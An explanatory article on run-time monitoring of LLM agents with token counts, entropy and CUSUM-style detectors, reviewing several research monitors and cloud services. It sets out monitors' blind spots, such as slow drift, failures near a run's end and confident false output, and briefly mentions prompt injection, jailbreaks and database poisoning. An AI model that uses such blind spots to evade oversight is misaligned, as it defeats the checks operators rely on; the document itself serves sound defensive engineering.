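# Monitoring LLM agents at run time with output entropy and token consumption

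## What can be measured while an LLM agent runs?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes text, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or someone stops it. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the software around an agent can count them. The software can also time each call, log the errors that tools return and, with some models, record the probability that the model gave to each token. These measurements are called telemetry. Run-time monitoring uses them to try to detect that an agent is in trouble while someone can still intervene.

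Four kinds of trouble matter here. An agent's reasoning can derail. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) collects reports of models that act against their own earlier reasoning or call tools that do not exist. An agent can also get stuck in a loop, repeating the same few actions without progress. It can send private data to an outsider, for instance because an attacker has planted instructions in a web page it reads. Finally, a user can jailbreak the model by wording a request so that the model does something its training should make it refuse. The obvious safeguard is an LLM judge, a second model that reads and rates what the agent writes. Judges are expensive, which is the main reason for the interest in cheaper signals.

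### One run, step by step

When a user asks an agent why a software test fails, the program that drives the agent, called the harness, sends the model instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call to run the test. The harness runs the test, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This cycle is one step. In later steps, the model might open the file that the error message points to, edit a line and run the test again, continuing until it gives a final answer. Everything from the request to the final answer is a run, which papers also call a "trajectory" or "episode".

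Wang and colleagues write a run as a sequence σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), where each a is an action and each s is a state of the system. They take from earlier work a test for finding the step at which a run starts to go wrong. Let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with action i corrected. Step i is faulty if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. Researchers can label old runs this way, but a live monitor cannot, because the test requires the outcomes of both the run and a corrected version. Wang and colleagues also find the test too narrow, since an agent can complete a task and still give an invented answer. Their own definition covers anything before, during or after execution that interrupts the task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively. Whether a smooth run with a wrong answer is "bad" therefore depends on who labels it.

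Developers can measure token consumption for each call to the model. *Create a model response*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, lists counts for input tokens, input tokens read from a cache, input tokens written to the cache, output tokens, and the output tokens used for reasoning. The cache lets the server avoid processing the same opening text again. The model generates reasoning tokens before it answers, and developers get at most a summary or an encrypted copy of that text. In one example on the page, a response uses 81 input tokens and 1,035 output tokens, 832 of them for reasoning, so the developer sees only a count for about four fifths of the output.

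The token count also arrives late. In OpenAI's example of streaming, where text arrives piece by piece, the usage field stays empty until the closing event. A monitor that depends on this field can therefore intervene only between calls.

The same record contains start and completion times in whole seconds, from which latency can be calculated, a status such as "completed", "failed" or "incomplete", and a field for errors. Tool calls appear as separate items, each with a name, arguments and a status. When a tool runs on the developer's side, its success or failure can be observed in the harness. In the sample response on the page, the error field includes a misalignment entry of the type "potentially_unintended_data_transfer". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes a misalignment monitor that the company runs on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in parallel with the customer's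 work.

Operators add their own measurements. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends that, in addition to latency and error rates, they record how many rounds of reasoning each agent goes through, which tools it picks, how often it escalates a case or completes the task, and how its confidence scores are distributed. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for many such fields so that records from different providers can be combined in one system.

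Raw token counts are tricky to interpret because the model processes the conversation again at every step of the loop, so input grows even when nothing is wrong. If the first call has 5,000 input tokens and each step adds 1,000, the twentieth call has 24,000, and the twenty calls together have 290,000. The input per call can also fall abruptly, because OpenAI lets developers set a threshold beyond which the server compacts the conversation.

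A judge that reads the whole conversation at each of the twenty steps also reads 290,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With Astra as the judge and 200 tokens of output per step, each run costs $2.90 for input and $0.20 for output, or $31,000 a day for 10,000 runs. A judge that reads only the new text at each step costs $0.44 a run, but it may miss anything that makes sense only in context. A smaller model or cached input would reduce the cost further. Token counts, by comparison, come with the response automatically.

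### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Before it writes a token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in some current models has 131,072 entries. The server then draws one. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability it had, and surprisal is the same number with the sign reversed:

$$s_j = -\log_2 p(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here t_j is the token at position j, and t_{<j} is everything before it, including the prompt. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

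Surprisal depends on the token that came out. Predictive entropy does not. It measures how spread out the probabilities were before the draw, over all tokens v in the vocabulary:

$$H_j = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid t_{<j}) \log_2 p(v \mid t_{<j})$$

Suppose four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes 0.97 × 0.044 = 0.043 bits to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 bits, for a total of 0.24 bits. If the four tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four options. Entropy is the average surprisal over many draws from the same distribution. If the server draws one of the unlikely tokens in the first case, the surprisal is 6.6 bits even though the entropy is only 0.24, so a monitor would detect the spike only if it recorded surprisal. In the second case, both measures are 2 bits whichever token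 is drawn.

Perplexity condenses a whole text of N tokens into one number, the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}$$

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely options each time. The model can also score text it didn't write, such as a user's prompt, if the operator can obtain probabilities for input tokens. Perplexity might therefore help spot strange prompts.

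Averaging over a long text can hide a single improbable token. Ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.97 and one with 0.01, have a perplexity of 1.63. A hundred tokens with the same single outlier have a perplexity of 1.08, close to the minimum of 1. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) address the same problem with entropy in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. Their basic measure is the mean entropy per token. Their refined measure adds the largest contributions from anywhere in the answer, because one moment of high uncertainty can reveal an error in an otherwise confident text. They also note that a model can produce a false statement with low entropy throughout, a limit that no formula removes.

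### Three quantities with one name

Papers on monitoring use the word entropy for different things, and a result about one does not carry over to another. Predictive entropy, as defined above, comes from a single pass of the model and has a value at every token. (Usage varies even here. Moslonka and colleagues call this quantity token-level entropy and keep "predictive entropy" for the uncertainty of the output as a whole.)

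To compute semantic entropy, the operator samples several answers to the same question, say ten, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy over the groups. If seven answers name Paris in various wordings and three name Lyon, the result is 0.88 bits. If all ten name Paris, it is zero, even if the wordings differ so much that the predictive entropy at single tokens was high. Semantic entropy is useful because it ignores uncertainty about phrasing. However, it requires ten generations instead of one, plus a comparison of their meanings, at every step of the agent's run that the operator wants to check.

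Character entropy applies the same formula to the frequencies of characters in a string, so it does not measure a model's uncertainty. A string of identical letters has zero bits per character, and one in which all sixteen hexadecimal digits appear equally often has 4. Passwords, keys and encoded files tend to score high, which makes the measure useful for looking for stolen data on its way out. However, it ignores the order of the characters. The string 0123456789abcdef gets the full 4 bits, even though a language model that has read the first half will be nearly certain of the rest. Similarly, an agent that copies a secret key from its context could write text with high character entropy but low predictive entropy.

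### Who can see which signals

Token counts are nearly always available. OpenAI and Google return them with each response, as did Anthropic as of 2025. Comparing counts between providers takes some care. Reasoning tokens usually count as output, but Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, notes that providers differ in how they report and bill them.

According to its documentation, OpenAI offers log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. They are attached to the text of the assistant's messages, but the documentation's example of a tool call contains only identifiers, a name, arguments and a status, so the part of the output in which an agent acts may have no log-probabilities at all. A larger restriction is that, according to OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, developers must remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is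 not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's two strongest models, do not support "none", so developers cannot measure their token-level uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but their users have to choose between reasoning and measuring uncertainty. Log-probabilities can be missing even when reasoning is off. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that they came back empty whenever the user asked for output in a fixed data format.

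Google has also moved away from returning log-probabilities. Its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* showed developers how to request them, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token, on its cloud service Vertex AI. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum about their absence from newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and the reply was that this is working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is thin evidence for a policy, but it fits the error message that another user quotes in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, where Vertex AI rejects the request as unsupported for the model. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities for J_Kvt. However, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes vendors' announcements, lists November 2, 2026 as the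 date Google deprecates Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and December 1 as the date it starts routing requests to newer models. The forum reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on October 13. Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities as of 2025.

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines have none of these problems. They can read the full probability distribution at every token, score any text and inspect the inner layers' activations, which no outside customer of a closed model can do. Many experiments on uncertainty signals use open-weight models for this reason, so their results do not translate directly into a monitor for an agent built on Astra or Gemini.

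Where a provider does return the top few tokens, the sum for the entropy has to stop early. Moslonka and colleagues work out how much this can lose. Let Q be the probability left over after the top K tokens, and suppose that the server draws only from the top M. The missing entropy is largest if Q is spread evenly over the M − K tokens in between, which gives

$$\Delta H_{\max} = -Q\,\bigl[\log_2 Q - \log_2(M-K)\bigr]$$

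On 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model, the median leftover probability fell below 0.0001 by K = 10. At that median, with M = 50, the loss is under 0.002 bits, which is negligible. But the median describes a typical token, and a monitor is meant to detect atypical ones. If a tenth of the probability lies outside the top ten tokens, the loss can reach 0.86 bits, or 2 bits if the server draws from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The truncated estimate is therefore least accurate where the model is most uncertain. The tests also used short answers to factual questions, which are very different from the output of a working agent.

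Temperature can also make entropy misleading. This setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the server samples a token, and at zero the server always picks the most likely token. Moslonka and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, typically report log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the developer chose. Entropy therefore stays informative at low temperatures, but it describes the model's raw distribution rather than the one used to pick the token.

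### How to score a monitor

A monitor turns such measurements into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose researchers test a monitor on 100 bad runs and 100 healthy runs, and it raises an alarm on 80 of the bad runs and 10 of the healthy ones. Its detection rate, the share of bad runs that trigger an alarm, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of healthy runs that trigger an alarm, is 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms triggered by bad runs, is 80 out of 90, or 89%. The base rate, the share of all runs that are bad, is 50% in this test. It would be far lower in most working systems, which would make the same monitor's precision much lower.

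Many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two bad runs score 5 and 3 and three good runs score 4, 2 and 1, the bad run scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing signals because it needs no threshold and does not change with the base rate. For the same reason, it can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. An operator who can tolerate a false alarm on only one healthy run in a hundred needs to know the detection rate at that setting, which can differ widely between two monitors with the same AUROC.

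## How does a monitor turn these measurements into an alarm?

The simplest alarm is a fixed cap. For example, an operator might set a limit of 500,000 tokens per run, and the harness stops any run that reaches it. A cap firmly limits the bill for each run, and it doesn't need a baseline, which is a record of healthy runs that shows what is normal. But the cap has to be high enough for the largest legitimate job, so an agent that usually needs 20,000 tokens could get stuck in a loop and use 25 times that amount before the harness stopped it.

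Operators can instead base the cap on the agent's own history. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests setting initial alarms at five times the session average for tokens, three times the baseline rate for tool calls, and twice the historical average for the cost of a multi-agent workflow.

### Why token counts break the usual rule

An alarm threshold set at a multiple of the average doesn't account for how much healthy runs vary, so monitors usually use a band around the mean, with its width measured in standard deviations. AWS advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data before setting alerts, because detectors with too little history raise false alarms and teams lose confidence in them. It recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. Its monitoring service, CloudWatch, can also learn a band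 that moves with trends and seasonal patterns.

If the measurements follow a bell curve, only 0.135% of healthy values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and another 0.135% lie more than three below it. With alarm limits at those two points, a monitor raises one false alarm per 370 observations on average, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by the statistics software maker SigmaXL.

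Token counts cannot fall below zero, and a few runs use far more tokens than the rest, so the counts do not follow a bell curve. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which compares the token use of eight models on coding tasks, finds that the distribution has a heavy right tail and that token counts vary most from run to run on the problems that use the most tokens.

This example assumes that token counts are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. If the median run uses 20,000 tokens, the mean is 20,000 × e^0.5, or about 33,000, and the standard deviation is 33,000 × √(e − 1), or about 43,000. The critical limit is then about 163,000 tokens, 8.1 times the median. The logarithm of 8.1 is about 2.1, so the limit is only 2.1 standard deviations above the center of the bell curve, and about 1.8% of healthy runs exceed it. An operator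 with 10,000 healthy runs a day would get 180 critical alerts instead of 13 or 14. AWS's cap of five times the average would be little better, with false alarms on 1.7% of runs. The lower edge of the band is about −97,000 tokens, so it can't flag any run, even one in which the agent gives up after a single step.

Taking logarithms before computing the band restores the 0.13% false-alarm rate. It also raises the limit to e³, or about 20, times the median, so the operator gets fewer false alarms but misses more runaway agents. Keeping a separate baseline for each kind of task is a better fix because it reduces the spread. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* finds that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem generally costs twice as much as the cheapest. If token counts for runs on the same problem are also log-normal, this twofold difference implies a log standard deviation of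 about a third, and the three-sigma limit falls to less than three times the median. Agents that do repetitive work would benefit most, since an unfamiliar task has no baseline.

Operators can also avoid assumptions about the curve by reading the threshold directly off healthy runs. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, take the highest score from each of n successful runs, sort these maxima and place the threshold just above number

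$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 301 successful runs and α = 10%, k is 272. If future healthy runs resemble the recorded ones, at most 10% of them will raise an alarm on average. The formula also shows how much data a strict limit needs. A budget of 1% takes at least 99 healthy runs and a budget of 0.1% takes 999, because with fewer runs k is larger than n and no threshold qualifies.

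These methods depend on a baseline of healthy runs, and researchers usually count a run as healthy if it succeeded. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs by customer-service agents in a simulated shop against five rules about orders, stock and refunds, and found violations in 21 of the runs. A monitor trained on such runs may treat some violations as normal.

### Several measurements at once

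A separate band for each measurement misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes them into account:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here x is the list of measurements for one step or run, μ is the average list over healthy runs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together. For two measurements with correlation ρ, expressed as numbers of standard deviations z₁ and z₂ from their means, the formula becomes

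$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose that output tokens and tool calls have a correlation of 0.9, because longer jobs need more of both. A run 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has an unremarkable distance of 1.5, while a run 1.5 above on tokens and 1.5 below on tool calls has a distance of 6.7. Neither measurement alone would trigger AWS's warning, but an agent that writes many tokens and makes few tool calls may well be stuck in its own reasoning.

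The distance requires a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get from a small baseline. With 43 measurements, the number in the monitor described below, Σ has 946 distinct entries. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each signal. It standardises three signals against successful runs, adds them up and sets the threshold at a quantile of the healthy scores. One signal comes from the model's internal activations, so operators with only API access leave it out. However, deviations in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so the run with many tokens and few tool calls would score zero if those were the two signals.

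A run should not be part of the baseline it is scored against. Including it would shift the baseline's mean and standard deviation towards that run, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* notes that this inflates AUROC.

### Adding up small deviations

An agent can go wrong gradually, without a single step that looks like an outlier. CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of deviations for this purpose:

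$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

At step t, z_t is the deviation from normal in standard deviations. The allowance k is subtracted at every step so that ordinary noise does not accumulate, and the total never falls below zero, so a long healthy stretch does not build up credit that hides later trouble. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, six steps might go as follows:

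| Step | Deviation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.9 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 3.4, alarm |

The largest deviation is 1.4 standard deviations, which about 8% of healthy steps would exceed under a bell curve. A band at two standard deviations would not trigger an alarm at any step.

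A threshold of 3 is low. SigmaXL gives 4 or 5 as typical, with an allowance of 0.5, which suits a lasting shift of one standard deviation. For a threshold of 5, the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms when the chart covers shifts in both directions. The average is about twice as long if the monitor checks only for increases. At a threshold of 3, a standard approximation gives about 120 steps, so an operator whose healthy runs last 20 steps would see roughly one false alarm in every six runs. These figures assume that steps are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that builds on its own earlier output. It is therefore safer to set the threshold, h, from recorded healthy runs, as with the quantile rule above.

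CUSUM reacts much faster than a band to a small, lasting shift, but more slowly to one huge spike if its threshold is high. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 per step and passes 5 after about ten steps. A three-sigma band takes about 44 steps on average, because a single value has to be a further two standard deviations above the new average to cross the limit, and that happens on 2.3% of steps. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the theory behind this advantage. Any detector with a given false-alarm rate has a proven lower bound on its delay, and CUSUM approaches that bound as false alarms become rare. The paper's learned CUSUM, applied to single tokens, catches the start of a false statement within 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a detector that scores each token separately at the same false-alarm rate. These delays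 cover only the onsets that the detectors caught.

*CURA* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents that operate a computer through its screen. At each step it standardises several signals, including the token count and the surprisal of the output, gives each a plus or minus sign depending on whether high or low values indicate trouble, and adds their sum to the running total. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, it catches 28% of failing runs, with a median of 42 steps remaining. A limit of 20% raises the share to 61% but reduces the median to 19 steps. The longer lead at the stricter setting is surprising, because a stricter threshold should delay alarms. The stricter setting probably catches mainly long failing runs, in which the total has time to build up. The measured false-alarm rates were within the limits, at 2.4% and 15.9%, but *CURA* measured them on the same successful runs it used to set the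 thresholds.

### Predicting the next step

Summing raw measurements would cause false alarms in healthy agents, because some measurements, such as the input per call, normally grow with every step. A monitor can avoid this by predicting the measurements at the next step and summing only the prediction errors. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests this approach on more kinds of failure than most other studies. It is a single-author preprint from August 2026, so its results need independent confirmation.

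Dubey's basic monitor describes each step with 43 numbers. Thirty-two summarise the text by hashing its three-letter sequences, which requires no language model. Four summarise the surprisal of the tokens. The other seven describe the action's type, latency, any error, and output length, which is the monitor's closest measure of token consumption.

For each group, an echo-state network predicts the next step's values. This is a recurrent network, one that carries a memory of earlier steps, whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Training only adjusts the final layer, which takes 1.7 seconds, against 68 for a conventional recurrent network. All training data come from healthy runs. The monitor then calculates the surprise at step t as

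$$q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{d}\left(\frac{\hat{x}^{(i)}_{t,d}-x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2$$

where x is the actual value of measurement d, x̂ is the prediction of network i out of K, and σ is the typical error on healthy runs that the networks did not train on. It standardises q and adds it to a CUSUM total.

The monitor computes a separate total for each of the three groups and raises an alarm when the highest total exceeds a threshold. Dubey keeps the groups separate because, in a single total, the other 39 numbers would mask a shift in the four surprisal numbers. The threshold is a quantile of the highest totals in healthy runs, set in the main tests for a false-alarm budget of 5%.

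Dubey reports results from 2,823 runs on three frameworks: LangGraph, AutoGen and a custom loop. The agents used three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are far behind current frontier models. It is also unclear how realistic the runs were, because 770 used real tools according to the introduction, all 2,823 did according to a later section, and the limitations mention mock tools.

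To know the onset, the step at which a run starts to go wrong, Dubey injected most of the failures deliberately. Detection rates varied widely across nine sets of runs by live agents, some of which contained only some of the failure classes:

| Injected failure | Share of failing runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Cascading tool errors | 0.17 to 1.00, at least 0.55 on seven of nine sets |
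| Drift to another goal | 0.66 to 0.86 on four of five sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The monitor detects changes in an agent's behaviour well but often misses bad information that leaves the behaviour unchanged. To address this, Dubey added nine measurements of the tools' results, such as whether they fit the query and whether structured data are valid. On 58 runs with malformed data, detection rose from 14% to 90%. The added measurements had no effect on frameworks where the corruption didn't change the recorded text of the results. Removing the surprisal numbers made almost no difference on the four data sets that included them, which is evidence against the idea that such a monitor depends mainly on token-level uncertainty.

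CUSUM needs time to accumulate evidence, so it works better when more steps remain after a failure begins. Over 1,002 runs with injected failures, Dubey compared the full monitor with a memoryless Mahalanobis distance that takes about 50 times less computation. The full monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. The number of remaining steps also explains most of a gap between two models on long research tasks. The monitor caught 57% of failures with Qwen and 38% with Gemini, but the Gemini runs typically ended four steps after the onset and the Qwen runs after eight. When Dubey compared runs with similar numbers of steps left, the rates were 56% and 53%.

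Many failures do not leave that much time. Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another project. When nine or more steps remained after the onset, it detected 51% of failures, against 17% for the Mahalanobis distance. When three or fewer remained, neither method detected any. Only 53 of the 771 failures had nine or more steps left, while 61% ended within three steps of the onset.

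Slow drift is hard to detect even in long runs. If an agent changes direction gradually, each step is easy to predict from the last, so the errors stay below the allowance and CUSUM has nothing to add up. Dubey found that slow drift evaded every monitor based on step-by-step surprise. Predicting the next step prevents false alarms from normal growth, but the monitor also adapts to abnormal growth if it is smooth enough.

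The monitor is fast enough to run at every step. Collecting the measurements takes a median of 0.67 milliseconds and scoring them takes about 0.2, so monitoring a typical step takes less than a millisecond, although collection alone exceeds a millisecond in one step in twenty. False alarms and the need to recalibrate the monitor for every model and configuration are bigger obstacles than speed. The monitor and an LLM judge each caught some failures that the other missed.

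Dubey's paper also includes a simulation in which a program generates the measurements directly, without running a language model. The monitor caught 71% of simulated failures and raised false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs. These results are weak evidence about real agents, because Dubey chose how each failure would appear in the data. The simulation is more useful for comparing parts of the monitor. A conventional recurrent network did better than the echo-state network once it too had separate totals for each group of measurements. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the totals separate, and the echo-state network mainly saves training time.

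### What other monitors measure and learn from

Healthy runs are easy to collect, but labelled failures are scarce and may not resemble future ones. Some monitors that train on healthy runs still need examples of failures to choose an alarm threshold.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors systems in which several agents work together. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on healthy runs tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. One autoencoder receives 35 measurements of each agent's work, including average, maximum and total token counts, timings, tool failures and repeated actions. Another of the 35 is the entropy of the agent's sequence of actions, which is different from output entropy. A second autoencoder receives numerical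 summaries of the text, and a third combines the two. Some measurements, such as total duration, are complete only when an agent has finished its part, so an alarm comes between agents rather than between steps.

Training used more than 2,000 healthy runs for each application, but Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold using 200 runs, half of which contained failures. They picked the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision. The failures came from the same application as the test failures, which probably makes the results look better than they should. The results also depend heavily on the kind of failure. When a malicious web page lured agents into following links repeatedly, the monitor using the 35 measurements detected 97% of attacks, with false alarms on 9% of healthy runs. When attackers had planted false information in the agents' database,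 it detected 80% of attacks, with false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, which is hardly better than guessing. The text autoencoder did better on these attacks, with 71% and 28%. The combined version was worse than chance, with 61% and 65%, so adding signals can make a monitor worse.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a monitor that converts the task and the sequence of steps into numerical summaries of their meaning, then checks whether the steps suit the task and form a plausible sequence. It doesn't measure tokens or uncertainty. Advani trained it on 5,752 good runs and chose the threshold with the help of artificial failures, which GPT-5 produced by inserting wrong steps into good runs. F1 was 0.88 to 0.94 on similar artificial failures. On two outside collections of failures, the monitor detected 86% and 92%, but those collections contain no good runs, so an alarm that always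 went off would have scored 100%. F1 also fell with run length, from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

*PrefixGuard* relies most on labelled failures. It converts the record of each step, including the tool, its arguments and the result, into word frequencies, which a recurrent network uses to estimate the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. The network is trained on thousands of runs with known outcomes, but nobody has to mark the step at which a run went wrong. With a target of at most 10% false alarms, it detected between 56% and 93% of failures on average, depending on the benchmark. On a customer-service benchmark, forecasting further ahead gave earlier warnings but missed more failures. A monitor that predicted failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failing runs, with 17% of the run remaining on average. One that predicted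 failure at any later point caught 88%, with 55% remaining. Their false-alarm rates were 12% and 11%, slightly above the target.

Huang and colleagues also show that a detection rate means little unless we know when the alarm came. On three of their four benchmarks, a simple method based on counts of tool calls and their status caught every failing run, but only when 4% to 8% of the run was left. The content of the step records also helped, as *PrefixGuard* ranked risky moments clearly better than a recurrent network that received only each tool's name and status. The tests used tasks that also appeared in the training data, so *PrefixGuard*'s performance on new tasks is unknown.

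| Monitor | What it measures | Use of labelled failures | When it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Text hashes, surprisal, actions, latency, output length | None for the basic monitor | After each step |
| Solomon and colleagues | Token counts, timings, tool use, text | To set the threshold | After each agent's part |
| Advani | Meaning of the task and the steps | Artificial ones, to set the threshold | After a sequence of steps |
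| Huang and colleagues | Words in the record of each step | For training | After each step |

### What cloud providers offer

Cloud providers have started to sell similar monitoring, based on simpler rules or on a language model. AWS combines CloudWatch's adaptive bands with detectors that customers set up themselves for loops and bursts of tool calls, and with a separate check for slow increases in the bill. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. Light statistical models flag unusual sessions, a more expensive reasoning step analyses them and explains its verdict, and a last layer examines individual tool calls. The service covers infinite loops and excessive token use as well as misuse of tools and privileges. The first layer keeps costs down, but the later layers analyse only the sessions it flags, so they can't find problems in the others.

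Customers have to request access, and the service only works for agents built with Google's Python toolkit and hosted on Google's runtime. They also have to record the contents of prompts and responses, which raises much greater privacy concerns than counting tokens. Google Cloud runs the analysis separately to avoid slowing the agent down, so the agent can keep working and spending money until the service reports a finding and someone acts on it.

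## Does token-level uncertainty show that an agent's reasoning has gone wrong?

Researchers first linked a model's uncertainty to its mistakes by studying single questions. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect hallucinations, which are false or invented statements. Unlike semantic entropy, the entropy production rate that Moslonka and colleagues proposed in 2025 needs only one answer, so it takes little enough computation to use at every step of a run.

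So far, the evidence is mostly against the idea that token-level uncertainty rises when an agent's reasoning goes wrong. It separates failed runs from successful ones fairly well with some models and not at all with others. An early signal would let a monitor warn the operator before the agent wastes more steps or does damage, but token-level uncertainty is a weak signal until shortly before the run ends.

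### Why a run is harder to judge than an answer

Small risks add up over a long run. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of success and a single failure ruins the run, the run's chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Most of these runs fail, but a monitor that correctly estimated the risk of each step at 2% would never find a step risky enough to flag.

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with some experiments of its own, show how much depends on that assumption. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose that an agent takes two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both, and multiplying the two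 gives 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, half of all runs succeed, and if one step needs heads and the other needs tails, none do. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact result is

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If an agent has a 98% success rate on each of 50 steps, its success rate for the whole run could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It is 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, and 0% if every run contains exactly one error. The average reliability of the steps is therefore not enough to calculate the risk of a run.

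Lin and colleagues measured how errors at different steps depend on one another in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. With both models tested, errors clustered in the same runs, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated how reliable the runs were. They recommend calibrating confidence against the run's outcome separately at each checkpoint, because the many early steps can otherwise hide overconfidence late in the run. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number.

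Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for alarms either. A monitor that gave every run in the 50-step example a 36% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't distinguish runs that fail from runs that succeed.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong file can go back and open the right one, so even a monitor that detected every wrong step would raise alarms on runs that end well. Sending an email to the wrong person is harder to undo, but a score that measures only the risk of error does not reflect that difference.

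Uncertainty also changes for harmless reasons. If a search returns four equally promising pages, choosing among them contributes 2 bits of entropy even though any choice would be fine. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that high uncertainty at a step could mean that the agent doesn't know what to do, or that several actions would work. Low uncertainty is just as ambiguous, since a clear but wrong tool result may well make the agent more confident in its next step.

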